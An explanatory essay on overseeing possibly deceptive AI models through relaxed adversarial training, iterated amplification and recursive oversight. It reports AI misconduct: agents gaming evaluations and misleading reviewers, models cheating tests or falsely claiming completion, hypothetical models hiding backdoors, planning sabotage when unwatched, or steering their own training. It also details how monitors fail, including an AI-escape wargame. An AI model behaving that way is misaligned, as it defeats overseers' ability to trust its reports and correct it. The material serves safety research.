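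The commenter suggested several solutions. P_M could predict how M would behave if training stopped now and deployment began immediately. This seems the cleanest option because the answer no longer depends on what the adversary does next, though Amp(M) must then reason about a deployment that will probably never happen. The overseer could also check whether the proposed situations are themselves alarming, since a prediction that deployment will include strange and dangerous situations is a warning regardless of what M would do in them. Or the overseer could skip pseudo-inputs and inspect M for a property such as myopia, an approach Hubinger had come to prefer by the time of that discussion.

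### What researchers have tried

Most experiments have tested parts of the idea, beginning with adversaries that must produce real inputs. Ziegler and colleagues used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes, and trained a classifier to filter out a language model's continuations of short stories if they introduced an injury. People then searched for injurious continuations that the classifier missed. Some used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements.

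Before adversarial training, and with a cautious threshold, about 0.003% of the filtered continuations of ordinary story openings contained an injury, so finding one by random sampling would have meant labelling some 30,000 examples. A person with the tool found one in 13 minutes. After training on several thousand such examples, the same search took 26 minutes, and a search without the tool took three times as long as before. The injury rate on ordinary openings hardly changed.

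The gap between 30,000 samples and 13 minutes shows that an average failure rate is a poor guide to how easily a determined search will find a failure. The doubling was also a modest gain for months of work. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, later called its results somewhat weak. One finding is more encouraging for Christiano's hope that requiring acceptable behaviour does little harm to performance. The filter rejected more than half of all continuations, yet raters preferred the unfiltered text only about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

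Ziegler and colleagues made the adversary's job slightly easier by letting attackers write any continuation, including ones the language model would hardly ever have produced. But the attackers still had to write the continuation out in full, so the method couldn't have found an RSA-2048 trigger.

Later researchers tested hidden triggers directly by planting a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor from the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. The RSA-2048 argument predicts this outcome when the adversary can't guess the trigger, but a planted backdoor doesn't show that training would produce one by itself.

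*Latent adversarial training* relaxes the adversary's job in a different way, by letting it change M's activations while M processes an ordinary input, instead of having to write or describe an input. The method grew out of an idea in the 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training*, which was to make a deceptive model believe that it is in deployment so that it reveals itself. If M contains a mechanism that amounts to "misbehave on seeing the factors", the adversary can try to push M into the state it would be in after seeing them, without knowing the factors.

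*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which applies the method to prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training, gives the procedure in full. Each training example has a prompt x, a harmless completion y and a harmful completion ỹ. Write f for the part of the network before the change and g for the part after it. The adversary adds a vector δ to the internal state f(x), and the training solves

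min over θ, max over δ, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) − loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. A low loss on a completion means that the model is likely to give it. The adversary therefore chooses δ to make the harmful completion likely and the harmless one unlikely, and the developers adjust θ to do the opposite. The length of δ must stay below 6.0. In this version the adversary acts at the embedding layer, where the network turns words into numbers, and at layers 8, 16 and 24. It improves δ over 16 steps, and the model trains for 500.

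The 2024 work on persistent harmful behaviours used the method on backdoors when the developers didn't know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the response. It used a separate collection of harmful text instead of examples of the triggered behaviour. For comparison, it also trained the same models to prefer harmless responses without the method's internal changes. This ordinary training embedded the backdoor more firmly in one case. The latent version was much more successful in every case, with no substantial sign of harm to the models when the trigger was absent.

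This is the best evidence so far that an adversary can work against a trigger it can't specify, which is the difficulty that motivated pseudo-inputs. However, the developers had a rough idea of the bad behaviour, and an overseer of a deceptive model might not. M's trigger could also be so tangled that only a very large change to M's internal state would set it off, and the limit on δ rules out such changes. Raising the limit creates the opposite problem, because a large enough change can make any model misbehave, including a good one that has merely learned to predict what a hostile opponent would do.

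The first factor of the pseudo-input penalty handles that trade-off by giving less weight to situations that are unlikely in deployment. Latent adversarial training handles it only by limiting the length of δ. A length of 6.0 doesn't correspond to any probability that a real input would put M in the resulting state, so we get no value for ε even if the model withstands every permitted change.

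## The recursion problem of an overseer built from the model it oversees

The pseudo-input penalty is at least a probability, but Amp(M) serves as both the adversary and the checker, and it also estimates the probabilities. The overseer therefore has to find a fault in M using copies of M, which may have the same fault.

Suppose M is the coding model again and plans to insert a vulnerability as soon as nobody reviews its work. The person in Amp(M) asks one copy of M to look for anything suspicious in M's past code, and another to predict what M would do without a reviewer. Both copies have the same plan as M, so both report that M is fine. The person receives two answers that agree, and the penalty is close to zero.

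*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* divides the difficulty into two problems. The *recursion problem* is how to keep Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably when M does. The *oversight problem* is how an acceptable Amp(M) can make an unacceptable M acceptable.

Either problem can occur without the other. If the model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 has no other fault, its copies will help the person honestly, because nobody has shown them the factors. Amp(M) is then an acceptable overseer, but it still has to find a well-hidden trigger. A model that calls every AI system safe, whatever the evidence, has a fault that a person could find in minutes by asking about an obviously dangerous system, but an overseer that relies on this model's judgement is useless. The model that plans to insert a vulnerability poses both problems.

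### From a circle to a chain

Hubinger argues by induction rather than trying to show that Amp(M) can oversee every possible M. Training produces models one after another, so a trusted early model can check the next few, and the last of those can check the few after that.

Call the models after successive training steps M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Let r be the smallest number of steps after which a model could deceive an overseer built from its earlier self. In other words, Mᵢ₊ᵣ might convince Amp(Mᵢ) that it is acceptable when it isn't. The argument then needs five premises:

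1. The first model is acceptable, and people in the loop can confirm this without relying on its word.
2. The guarantee has to hold only for models that training can actually reach from there.
3. The overseer is Amp(Mᵢ), where Mᵢ is an earlier version that has already passed inspection. If Mᵢ is acceptable, so is Amp(Mᵢ).
4. Fewer than r steps separate Mᵢ from any model that Amp(Mᵢ) inspects.
5. When Amp(Mᵢ) finds a fault, it can locate the step where the fault entered, and developers can retrain from just before that step in a way that avoids it.

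If all five premises hold, Amp(M₀) can clear every model up to Mᵣ₋₁. That model becomes the basis of the next overseer, and the process repeats until training ends. This avoids the circularity because the overseer never contains the model it is checking. The second half of premise 3 isn't obvious, because copies that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable as a group.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. In a later discussion, Hubinger said that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has already lost. His critic thought this too pessimistic, because an overseer trained from start to finish to detect deception might become very good at it, unless the model were much smarter than the overseer. Even if the critic is right, preventing deception looks easier than detecting it.

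The drawback is that the guarantee depends on M's training history, so a company that obtains M's weights without the earlier versions can't repeat the argument.

r is the number of steps to successful deception, not to the first fault. M may become unacceptable after a single step, and the scheme still works as long as Amp(Mᵢ) can detect this.

### Finding the step where a fault entered

If r is 8, Amp(M₀) can inspect seven models, M₁ to M₇. Hubinger proposes a *binary search*, which halves the range of suspect models with each inspection.

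Suppose the fault entered at M₆. The overseer first inspects the middle model, M₄, which is fine, so the fault must have entered later. It then inspects M₆, which is faulty, and finally M₅, which is fine. The fault therefore entered between M₅ and M₆, and the developers retrain from M₅. Three inspections are always enough because there are eight possible results (the fault entered at one of the seven models or not at all), and each inspection halves the number remaining. If r were 1,024, ten inspections would cover 1,023 models.

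The search works only if a fault persists once it has appeared. Suppose M₂ and M₃ are faulty, M₄ and M₅ behave well, and the fault returns in M₆. The overseer inspects the same three models, gets the same three results and recommends retraining from M₅. But the cause of the fault in M₂ may still be dormant in M₅, and retraining may bring it out again.

A fault that appears briefly and really disappears is less worrying, since only M₇ becomes part of the next overseer. If developers are confident that faults persist, they can save effort by inspecting M₇ first and searching the other models only if it fails. Otherwise, they can inspect all seven.

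If developers retrain until a model passes, they select for models that pass, including faulty ones that the overseer misses. Suppose training produces a faulty M₇ 10% of the time, the overseer misses 1% of faulty models, and good models always pass. Then about 0.11% of the models that pass are faulty. If training instead produces a faulty model 90% of the time, about 8% of the models that pass are faulty, so a good overseer can't make up for a training process that nearly always goes wrong.

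### How misses add up over many rounds

When an overseer is built from the model it oversees, a flawed model that passes inspection becomes the basis for the next inspector. A single missed flaw can therefore compromise all later oversight, whereas in ordinary quality control a later inspector may catch what an earlier one missed.

If the miss rate is 0.1% per round and misses in different rounds are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, over 100 rounds, and about 63% over 1,000 rounds. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 1,000 rounds would require a miss rate of about one in 100,000.

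Assuming that misses are independent may be too pessimistic. If all the misses would come from one flaw in the inspection method, and there is a 0.1% chance that the method has that flaw, then the risk over 1,000 rounds is still only 0.1%, though inspecting more often would not lower it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They had language models play four games in which a *Guard* oversees a *Houdini*, usually a more capable model, that tries to defeat the oversight. They described skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

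p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated equal to the Houdini wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers measured how these ratings rise with the model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In their theory, game skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability and eventually levels off.

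A chain of n overseers divides the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into n equal steps. Every Guard has to win, so the chain's chance of success is the product of each Guard's chance of winning. For each game, the researchers looked for the n that maximizes this product. The table gives the results for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | What happens | Chain succeeds |
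|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposing answers, and the Guard picks the one it thinks is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to vote out one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | In a five-month role-play, an AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

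Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who picks at random would get half the answers right. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

The theory also shows that splitting a gap into smaller steps helps only when checking is easier than hiding, because every additional step is another chance to fail. Suppose Guard and Houdini are equally skilled at a game whenever their general ability is equal, and skill rises point for point with ability. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal ability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58% of the time.

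It isn't clear that these percentages carry over to iterated amplification. Each Guard was a single model judging a more capable one by its behaviour, whereas Amp(Mᵢ) combines several copies with a person and may be as capable as the model it inspects. Engels and colleagues also simulated only single steps, and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. Their Houdinis were deceptive because they were prompted to be. Still, in Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which suggests that ability can favour the overseer.

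In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis (the models inserting backdoors) won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

### Whether training changes a model gradually

Premise 4 is useful only if r is large enough to leave time for an inspection. Hubinger expects it to be, because training changes a model slowly and continuously, so there should always be a recent version whose amplified form can evaluate the current one.

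Wei Dai, a researcher who discussed the scheme with Hubinger online, asked why this was a safe assumption. Hubinger replied that he would be fairly surprised if future machine learning techniques weren't smooth in this way. Dai countered that people can sometimes improve something without a long series of small changes, so there must be algorithms that can do the same. As an example, he imagined ordinary training with an added pattern recogniser that notices where a series of updates is heading and jumps straight there.

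Hubinger's expectation fits the way developers train models now, but small updates don't guarantee a large r. r depends on how quickly M becomes able to deceive Amp(Mᵢ), and M may lack only one thing it needs to do so. Suppose M already has an unacceptable aim and the skill to hide it, but doesn't know that anyone inspects it. Amp(Mᵢ) might overlook the aim because M has never acted on it. If M then learns about the inspections from one document, its weights may barely change, but it may be able to deceive its overseer a few steps later.

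Developers can't infer r from a record of passed inspections either, because a model passes if it has no fault or if it successfully deceives the overseer. They could train a copy of Mᵢ to fool Amp(Mᵢ) and count the steps it needs. That count would only be an upper bound on r, because another route to deception might be shorter.

Dai also described a failure that involves no deception by the model. While thinking about an unrelated topic, M might happen on a line of thought that triggers a flaw in the overseer's judgement and earns a good score. Training then strengthens that line of thought, exploiting the flaw through trial and error. An overseer looking for bad intentions in M would find none.

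Hubinger called this a real concern but answered that such an attack should develop slowly, so an overseer that inspects the whole sequence of models could see it forming and have the developers retrain from a point before it began. Many such attacks also exploit something that M knows and its overseer doesn't, but Amp(M) should know everything M knows.

Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much, since a strong argument would have to cover every class. Even a simple training process, given enough computing power, might eventually find every flaw. And the point of iterated amplification is to benefit from better training methods, so its defenders can't assume that training will remain simple. Hubinger agreed that every class needs an answer. He hoped that a better understanding of models would let the overseer approve only models it can verify are being transparent.

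Dai's second objection weakens the induction more than his first. Because r counts only the steps until M can deceive its overseer, checking more often than every r steps doesn't protect against a flaw that training exploits without deception. Dai added that M and its overseer are both weak in the earliest rounds, so even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Hubinger relies on the person at that stage, who would need tools good enough to understand a simple model without M's help. He expects the person to drop out fairly soon, once M has learned to split questions. After that, Amp(M) is M consulting copies of itself.

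### Models that steer or outgrow their training

The induction assumes that M doesn't influence its own training, but a capable model might influence its own updates, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers strengthen or weaken the behaviour that M shows, so they can't correct behaviour it never shows in training. A model that understood this could protect an aim from change, or push its own development in a direction it preferred.

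This threatens two premises. M could come to deceive Amp(Mᵢ) sooner than it would under undirected training, which makes r smaller. It could also make a planned attack look like an accident of training. As a defence, Hubinger proposes verifying that M is myopic, since a myopic model has no reason to influence what it becomes later. The induction then depends on whether the overseer can check for myopia before M has learned to steer its training.

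M can also surpass its overseer without steering anything because, as Hubinger concedes, it may become stronger than the targets it imitates. An older overseer is easier to trust because more inspections separate it from any recent fault, but M has had more time to surpass it.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Distillation may pass a fault from one model to the next even if every training example looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then train a student model on only the outputs that contain nothing but numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

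Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. The change that gave the teacher a preference for cats also slightly changed the numbers it produces. Training the student to match those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so the student picks up some of the preference. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that their mathematical result covers only a single training step, and warns that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through entirely safe data.

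Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

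Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. It was much weaker between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

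Iterated amplification is close to the worst case, because each model normally starts from the previous model's weights. Subliminal learning doesn't break the induction by itself, since an acceptable teacher has no unacceptable trait to pass on. But it makes missed faults last longer and makes them harder to repair. If Amp(M₀) finds a fault in M₆ and the developers return to M₅, they must also discard any training data that M₆ helped to produce. Screening the data for suspicious content may not be enough, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing.

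Inspecting the weights looks more promising. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from how training changed a student's weights, without access to the data. The checkpoint scheme already stores successive versions of M, so an overseer could examine how the weights changed between them. However, detecting a fondness for an animal is a much easier test than detecting an aim that nobody has thought to look for.

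### Audits and repairs by existing models

Developers have begun to use existing models to test and repair others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept those that raised scores on several public tests. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen.

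A smaller experiment more closely resembles the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

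This is encouraging evidence that a somewhat weaker model can do useful repair work on a stronger one, but it doesn't meet the premises of the induction. Nobody had established that Sonnet 5 was acceptable in the required sense, or estimated how far Opus 4.8 could develop before it could deceive Sonnet 5. The repair also didn't involve finding the step where a fault entered. Sonnet 5 chose data by the audit score, so some of the improvement may be specific to the audit, although the researchers rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested. The method also needs a measure of each fault, and there wouldn't be one for a deceptive model's hidden aim.

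The same work contains a mild case of the recursion problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The agents, the reviewer and the model that later confirmed the suspected cases were all Opus 4.8. The 2.4% therefore includes only cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised in copies of itself, and the true rate could be higher.

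Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine the induction when each step is a new model generation. In the plan they criticise, people confirm that a first agent isn't scheming. That agent helps gather evidence that the second isn't scheming, the second does the same for the third, and so on. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever sabotages the work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, and a developer might release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

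Current models already make such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Neither behaviour is a catastrophe, but an overseer that behaved the same way might report an inspection it never completed.

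Their other main worry is evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose three audits each have a 10% chance of missing a fault. If the audits are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot because the same model designed them, all three may miss it 10% of the time. At that rate, a chain of ten generations with a fault in each would let at least one through about 65% of the time, compared with the 1% its developers had calculated.

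## Whether a system assembled from acceptable copies stays acceptable

The induction assumes that a system built from copies of an acceptable model is also acceptable. But one commenter said Christiano's proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

Any guarantee leaves M with some small risk ε, and Amp(M)'s risk may be about the same or much larger, depending on how M fails. Christiano pictured a group of copies of himself. One day in a million, a copy might feel an urge to destroy everything, a kind of failure that can happen on any question but rarely does. Or a clever argument might persuade a copy to sabotage the group, and the same argument would then persuade all the others. In 2016 he proposed *reliability amplification* for rare, random failures and *security amplification* for inputs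 that cause failure nearly every time.

### Outvoting a bad copy

Amplification on its own makes random failures more common. If Amp(M) combines ten answers, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad answer can spoil the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. If another round makes each of those ten answers depend on ten more, the result is bad 63% of the time.

Redundancy, by contrast, can make the system more reliable than a single copy. Suppose five independent copies answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. At least three copies must be wrong for the majority to be wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time.

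Christiano wanted protection against malice as well as error. He modelled each copy as following an acceptable policy with probability 1 − ε and being an adversary with probability ε. Three copies discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of three copies independently has a probability ε = 1% of being an adversary, two or more are adversaries only 0.03% of the time, and Christiano treats those cases as lost. A single adversary is more common, occurring about 3% of the time. If the group then chose at random, it would follow the adversary a third of the time, and the risk would be back at 1%. Voting therefore helps only to the extent that acceptable copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they cut the adversary's success rate from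 one in three to one in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3%.

That still isn't enough to offset a round of amplification that multiplies the risk by ten. The group could vote in layers, with three committees of three, but every layer takes up time that the copies could have spent on the question. Say one amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one layer of voting costs Δ in capability and divides the failure rate by R. Undoing the damage takes log R′/log R layers, so the whole process makes progress only if

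Δ′ > Δ · log R′/log R.

With R′ = 10 and R = 3, each layer must lose less than about half of what an amplification gains. Christiano thought this condition was quite plausible but not certain.

Majority voting also depends on there being one right answer, as there is when engineers run a calculation three times and take the majority, but many questions have no single right answer. If a copy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers can't agree with each other, voting can't bring the risk of a bad answer below 1%. Tasks with many steps are harder still, because a copy may have a private plan that the others can't continue if that copy fails. The copies also need to be about equally capable. Christiano noted that in a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably have far more influence than its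 one vote.

More recent work on combining models has a similar limit. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk about drawing outputs from several models, Adam Kalai described safety guarantees that hold if more than half of the models are good, even if an adversary controls the rest. He had no answer to how developers would get the good models. If every model is a copy of M, assuming that more than half are good is hardly weaker than assuming that M is good.

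### Copies that fail together

The five-copy calculation, like the one for three audits, assumes that the copies' errors are independent. Suppose each copy still errs 10% of the time, but all copies get the same 1% of inputs wrong and their other errors are independent. Five copies together then err 1.6% of the time instead of 0.9%, and a hundred copies still err 1% of the time because adding copies doesn't remove the shared errors.

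A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes failure more likely on questions where M usually fails. If five copies each fail independently 60% of the time, the majority fails 68% of the time. The commenter also wondered where a risk of malice that doesn't depend on the input would come from. In a neural network, the natural source is the randomness developers add when they draw an answer from it. Without that randomness, copies of M give identical answers to identical questions, so voting makes no difference.

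Randomness gives no protection against an aim that M always has. It might help against a deceptive model that can't recognise deployment and so has to defect at random. If each of three copies independently defects once in a million steps, two of them will defect on the same step about three times in a trillion steps. But M could decide when to defect based on some feature of the question, such as the number of letters in it. Every copy that saw the question would then defect together, even though the defections would look random to an outsider.

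Measurements on current models suggest that shared mistakes are a practical concern, even without deception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far different language models make the same errors. Raw agreement is a poor guide. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The usual correction takes the observed agreement c_obs, subtracts the agreement c_exp expected by chance, and divides by the most that could be left:

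(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

If those two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. The researchers' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, since a capable judge has more in common with a capable model. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the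 questions, with 51% against 41%.

Goel and colleagues compared different models, whereas Amp(M) consists of copies of one, so its copies' errors should overlap more. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so replacing some of the copies with another company's model may provide less independence than it appears to. But these were mistakes on exam questions, which can't show whether copies of M would share a harmful aim. The judges also marked whole answers, not answers to the small sub-questions that a person in Amp(M) would hand out.

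### Keeping the whole input from every copy

Because voting can't remove a weakness that all the copies share, security amplification tries to stop attacks from reaching them intact. The measure of success is how hard it is to find an input that makes the system misbehave, so an attack that nobody could find in practice would be tolerable.

Christiano proposes *meta-execution*, in which no copy sees the whole input. A copy assessing a transit proposal receives something like "a proposal with the parts [a] and [b]". Each bracket points to another copy, which has seen that part and can answer questions about it. If [a] is long, that copy sees only further pointers. The reasoning is divided in the same way, so no copy sees all of it either.

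The argument that this improves security needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagined choosing questions at random by any method he might reasonably think of. Half the time, the method is to choose a random question and then take one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the chance of getting question Q, then its complexity is k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q), so less likely questions are more complex.

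Now take a sub-question such as "When did this happen?" It comes up when someone asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, and also when someone asks whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the sub-question Q′, then

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …)/2N.

The sub-question is therefore simpler than the original as long as the original makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With N = 16, that is one part in 32, so each sub-question has to lose about five bits of information about where it came from.

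Suppose every question can be split into simpler ones until the pieces are too basic to split, and these basic pieces are simpler than the simplest attack that works on one copy. Then a group of copies can break any attack into individually harmless pieces. An attacker needs a more complex attack to defeat the group, and a group made of such groups is even harder to attack. Christiano expected this to continue until no feasible attack remained.

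Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, but he thought a better one could be found. He also suggested a way to test the starting point. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and deliberate searching should find attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often than random choice, so it is practical to check that 100 million random questions contain no attack. He felt fairly safe assuming this for a careful, well-briefed person, which corresponds to about 27 bits of complexity, but quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰ questions, or about 100 bits.

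Christiano said explicitly that security amplification removes only the weaknesses M inherited from the human it learned from. Weaknesses that come from the training process remain, and these include most of the failures in this debate, such as the RSA-2048 trigger. Amp(M) might be safe from that trigger, because splitting the digits among many copies would keep any one copy from seeing both factors. But distillation then produces a single model that reads the whole input at once. That model learns the group's answers to the training questions, but nothing ensures that it also learns the group's resistance to a trigger that never appeared in training.

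### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tried out meta-execution on three imagined weaknesses. In one, a copy fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". If copies represent a sentence as "the claim that [x] has property [y]", where [y] leads to "doesn't have property [z]", they can work out its meaning without any of them putting the three words together. They can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't force a particular unusual phrase to appear. The phrase may still appear by accident in a long computation, but voting can reduce this small random risk. If the phrase were as common as "one more", Christiano would give up on the model.

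The second weakness is that an argument can persuade people more than it should. Handling the words separately doesn't help, because a copy eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano proposes judging it indirectly. A copy asks whether "[x] follows from [a] and [b]", rather than reading the premises and asking whether the conclusion feels right. It then looks at the record of how the group reached its verdict and asks whether that process should have persuaded anyone.

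An argument might convince a copy, then convince it again when it reviews the steps, and again when it reviews the review. If such an argument exists, attacking the system will never be harder than finding it, however many rounds of review are added. Christiano found it difficult to think of a plausible example, and suspected that an argument that passed every review might simply be a good one. That is more reassuring when the reviewer is a thoughtful person than when it is M. The reviewers at every level are copies of M, so if M is too easily impressed by some kind of reasoning, it will also be too easily impressed by a summary of that reasoning, and passing ten reviews may be little better than passing one.

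His third example is an intuition that nobody can break down, where someone answers a question in twenty seconds but can't explain why. Most such answers may be fine, but a few may be badly wrong, as when a thought experiment about simulations and torture makes a person panic. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on one of the bad answers. Christiano suggested changing the reasoning around the intuition so that less depends on it, which works only if the group knows which intuitions to distrust.

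### Harmless steps in a harmful program

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* lists the winning entries, two of which concern security amplification.

Eric Langlois argued that meta-execution can protect every copy and still leave the group vulnerable to attack, because the group can act as a general-purpose computer. One pointer could hold the computer's memory and another its current position, while each copy carries out a single instruction, such as changing a 0 to a 1 and moving to the next position. An attacker who can get the group to treat the input as a program can then make it compute anything, even though no copy has seen anything dangerous or done anything wrong.

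A group that can run arbitrary programs needn't run every program it is given. Langlois doubted that the ability itself could be avoided. Engineers have often accidentally built systems that can run arbitrary programs. In an attack called return-oriented programming, an intruder who can't add any code strings together fragments of the code already there. An Amp(M) flexible enough to answer general questions probably also has enough fragments to build arbitrary programs.

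William Saunders added that meta-execution, which makes individual copies less vulnerable by limiting the information each one sees, also makes it harder for the group to notice harmful inputs. If such inputs remain possible, noticing them is the group's best defence. Copies that see only small pieces may miss them, much as a lawyer who reads one clause of a contract may miss a trap that is obvious from the whole.

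Christiano later wrote, in a note added to his original proposal, that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work. Few people have pursued the idea since. One reader searched LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, for discussion of security amplification and meta-execution, and found a single passing mention in three years.

### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

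Wei Dai, who won the largest share of the prize ($5,000), asks in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) whether the copies would still be corrigible, in the broad sense of being helpful and keeping users in control, after the work is split among them. He starts with the example of translation. A good translator can't explain most of what they know about French and uses that knowledge only when reading a real sentence, so a group in which nobody reads more than a few words will translate badly.

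Dai suspected that people's sense of corrigibility works like this too. A person can tell that a plan takes control away from someone, but perhaps only when they see the plan and know who it affects. If M learns from large pieces of human work, it may also learn from people whom some input has misled or manipulated, but if the pieces are small, it never learns the judgement that was supposed to make it safe. The same choice arises if Amp(M) learns corrigibility later from other people, since it must show them either large pieces or small ones.

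Christiano accepted that the system might lose some skills. After enough rounds, he wrote, it might know no French and only be able to tell the user to consult a dictionary. He described its overseer as able to answer just the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of such an overseer could still become arbitrarily capable and relearn lost skills from the outside world.

Unlike losing French, losing corrigibility is not tolerable. A copy that only answers simple questions may not need much sense of corrigibility to avoid causing a catastrophe by itself. But the overseer must recognise unacceptable behaviour in M, which requires the judgement Dai expected to disappear. His objection therefore seems stronger against using Amp(M) to inspect M than against using it to answer questions.

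One real attraction of Christiano's limited overseer is that, if a billion simple questions are enough to build everything else, people could in principle write out all the answers as a table and check it. At 30 seconds an entry, that would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work, or 4,000 people a year. Nothing in the table could be plotting, but Langlois's objection would still apply in full, because harmless entries can be combined into any program.

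### Goals that no participant has

Christiano saw two ways a group of corrigible copies could start to pursue a goal of its own, even if no attacker supplies the program.

One way a group of acceptable copies can go wrong is by accident, through a sensible division of work. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values, and another asks which action is best according to that description. Together, these questions make the group search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description, as in the earlier example of the transit plan that ruins residential streets. Langlois thought amplification would lead to this kind of search very easily, because "What would this action lead to?" and "How good is that?" are such natural sub-questions. Christiano agreed that ordinary good sense wouldn't prevent it. He thought the person in charge would have to know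 which kinds of search are dangerous and avoid them, and he was relying on further theoretical progress to identify them.

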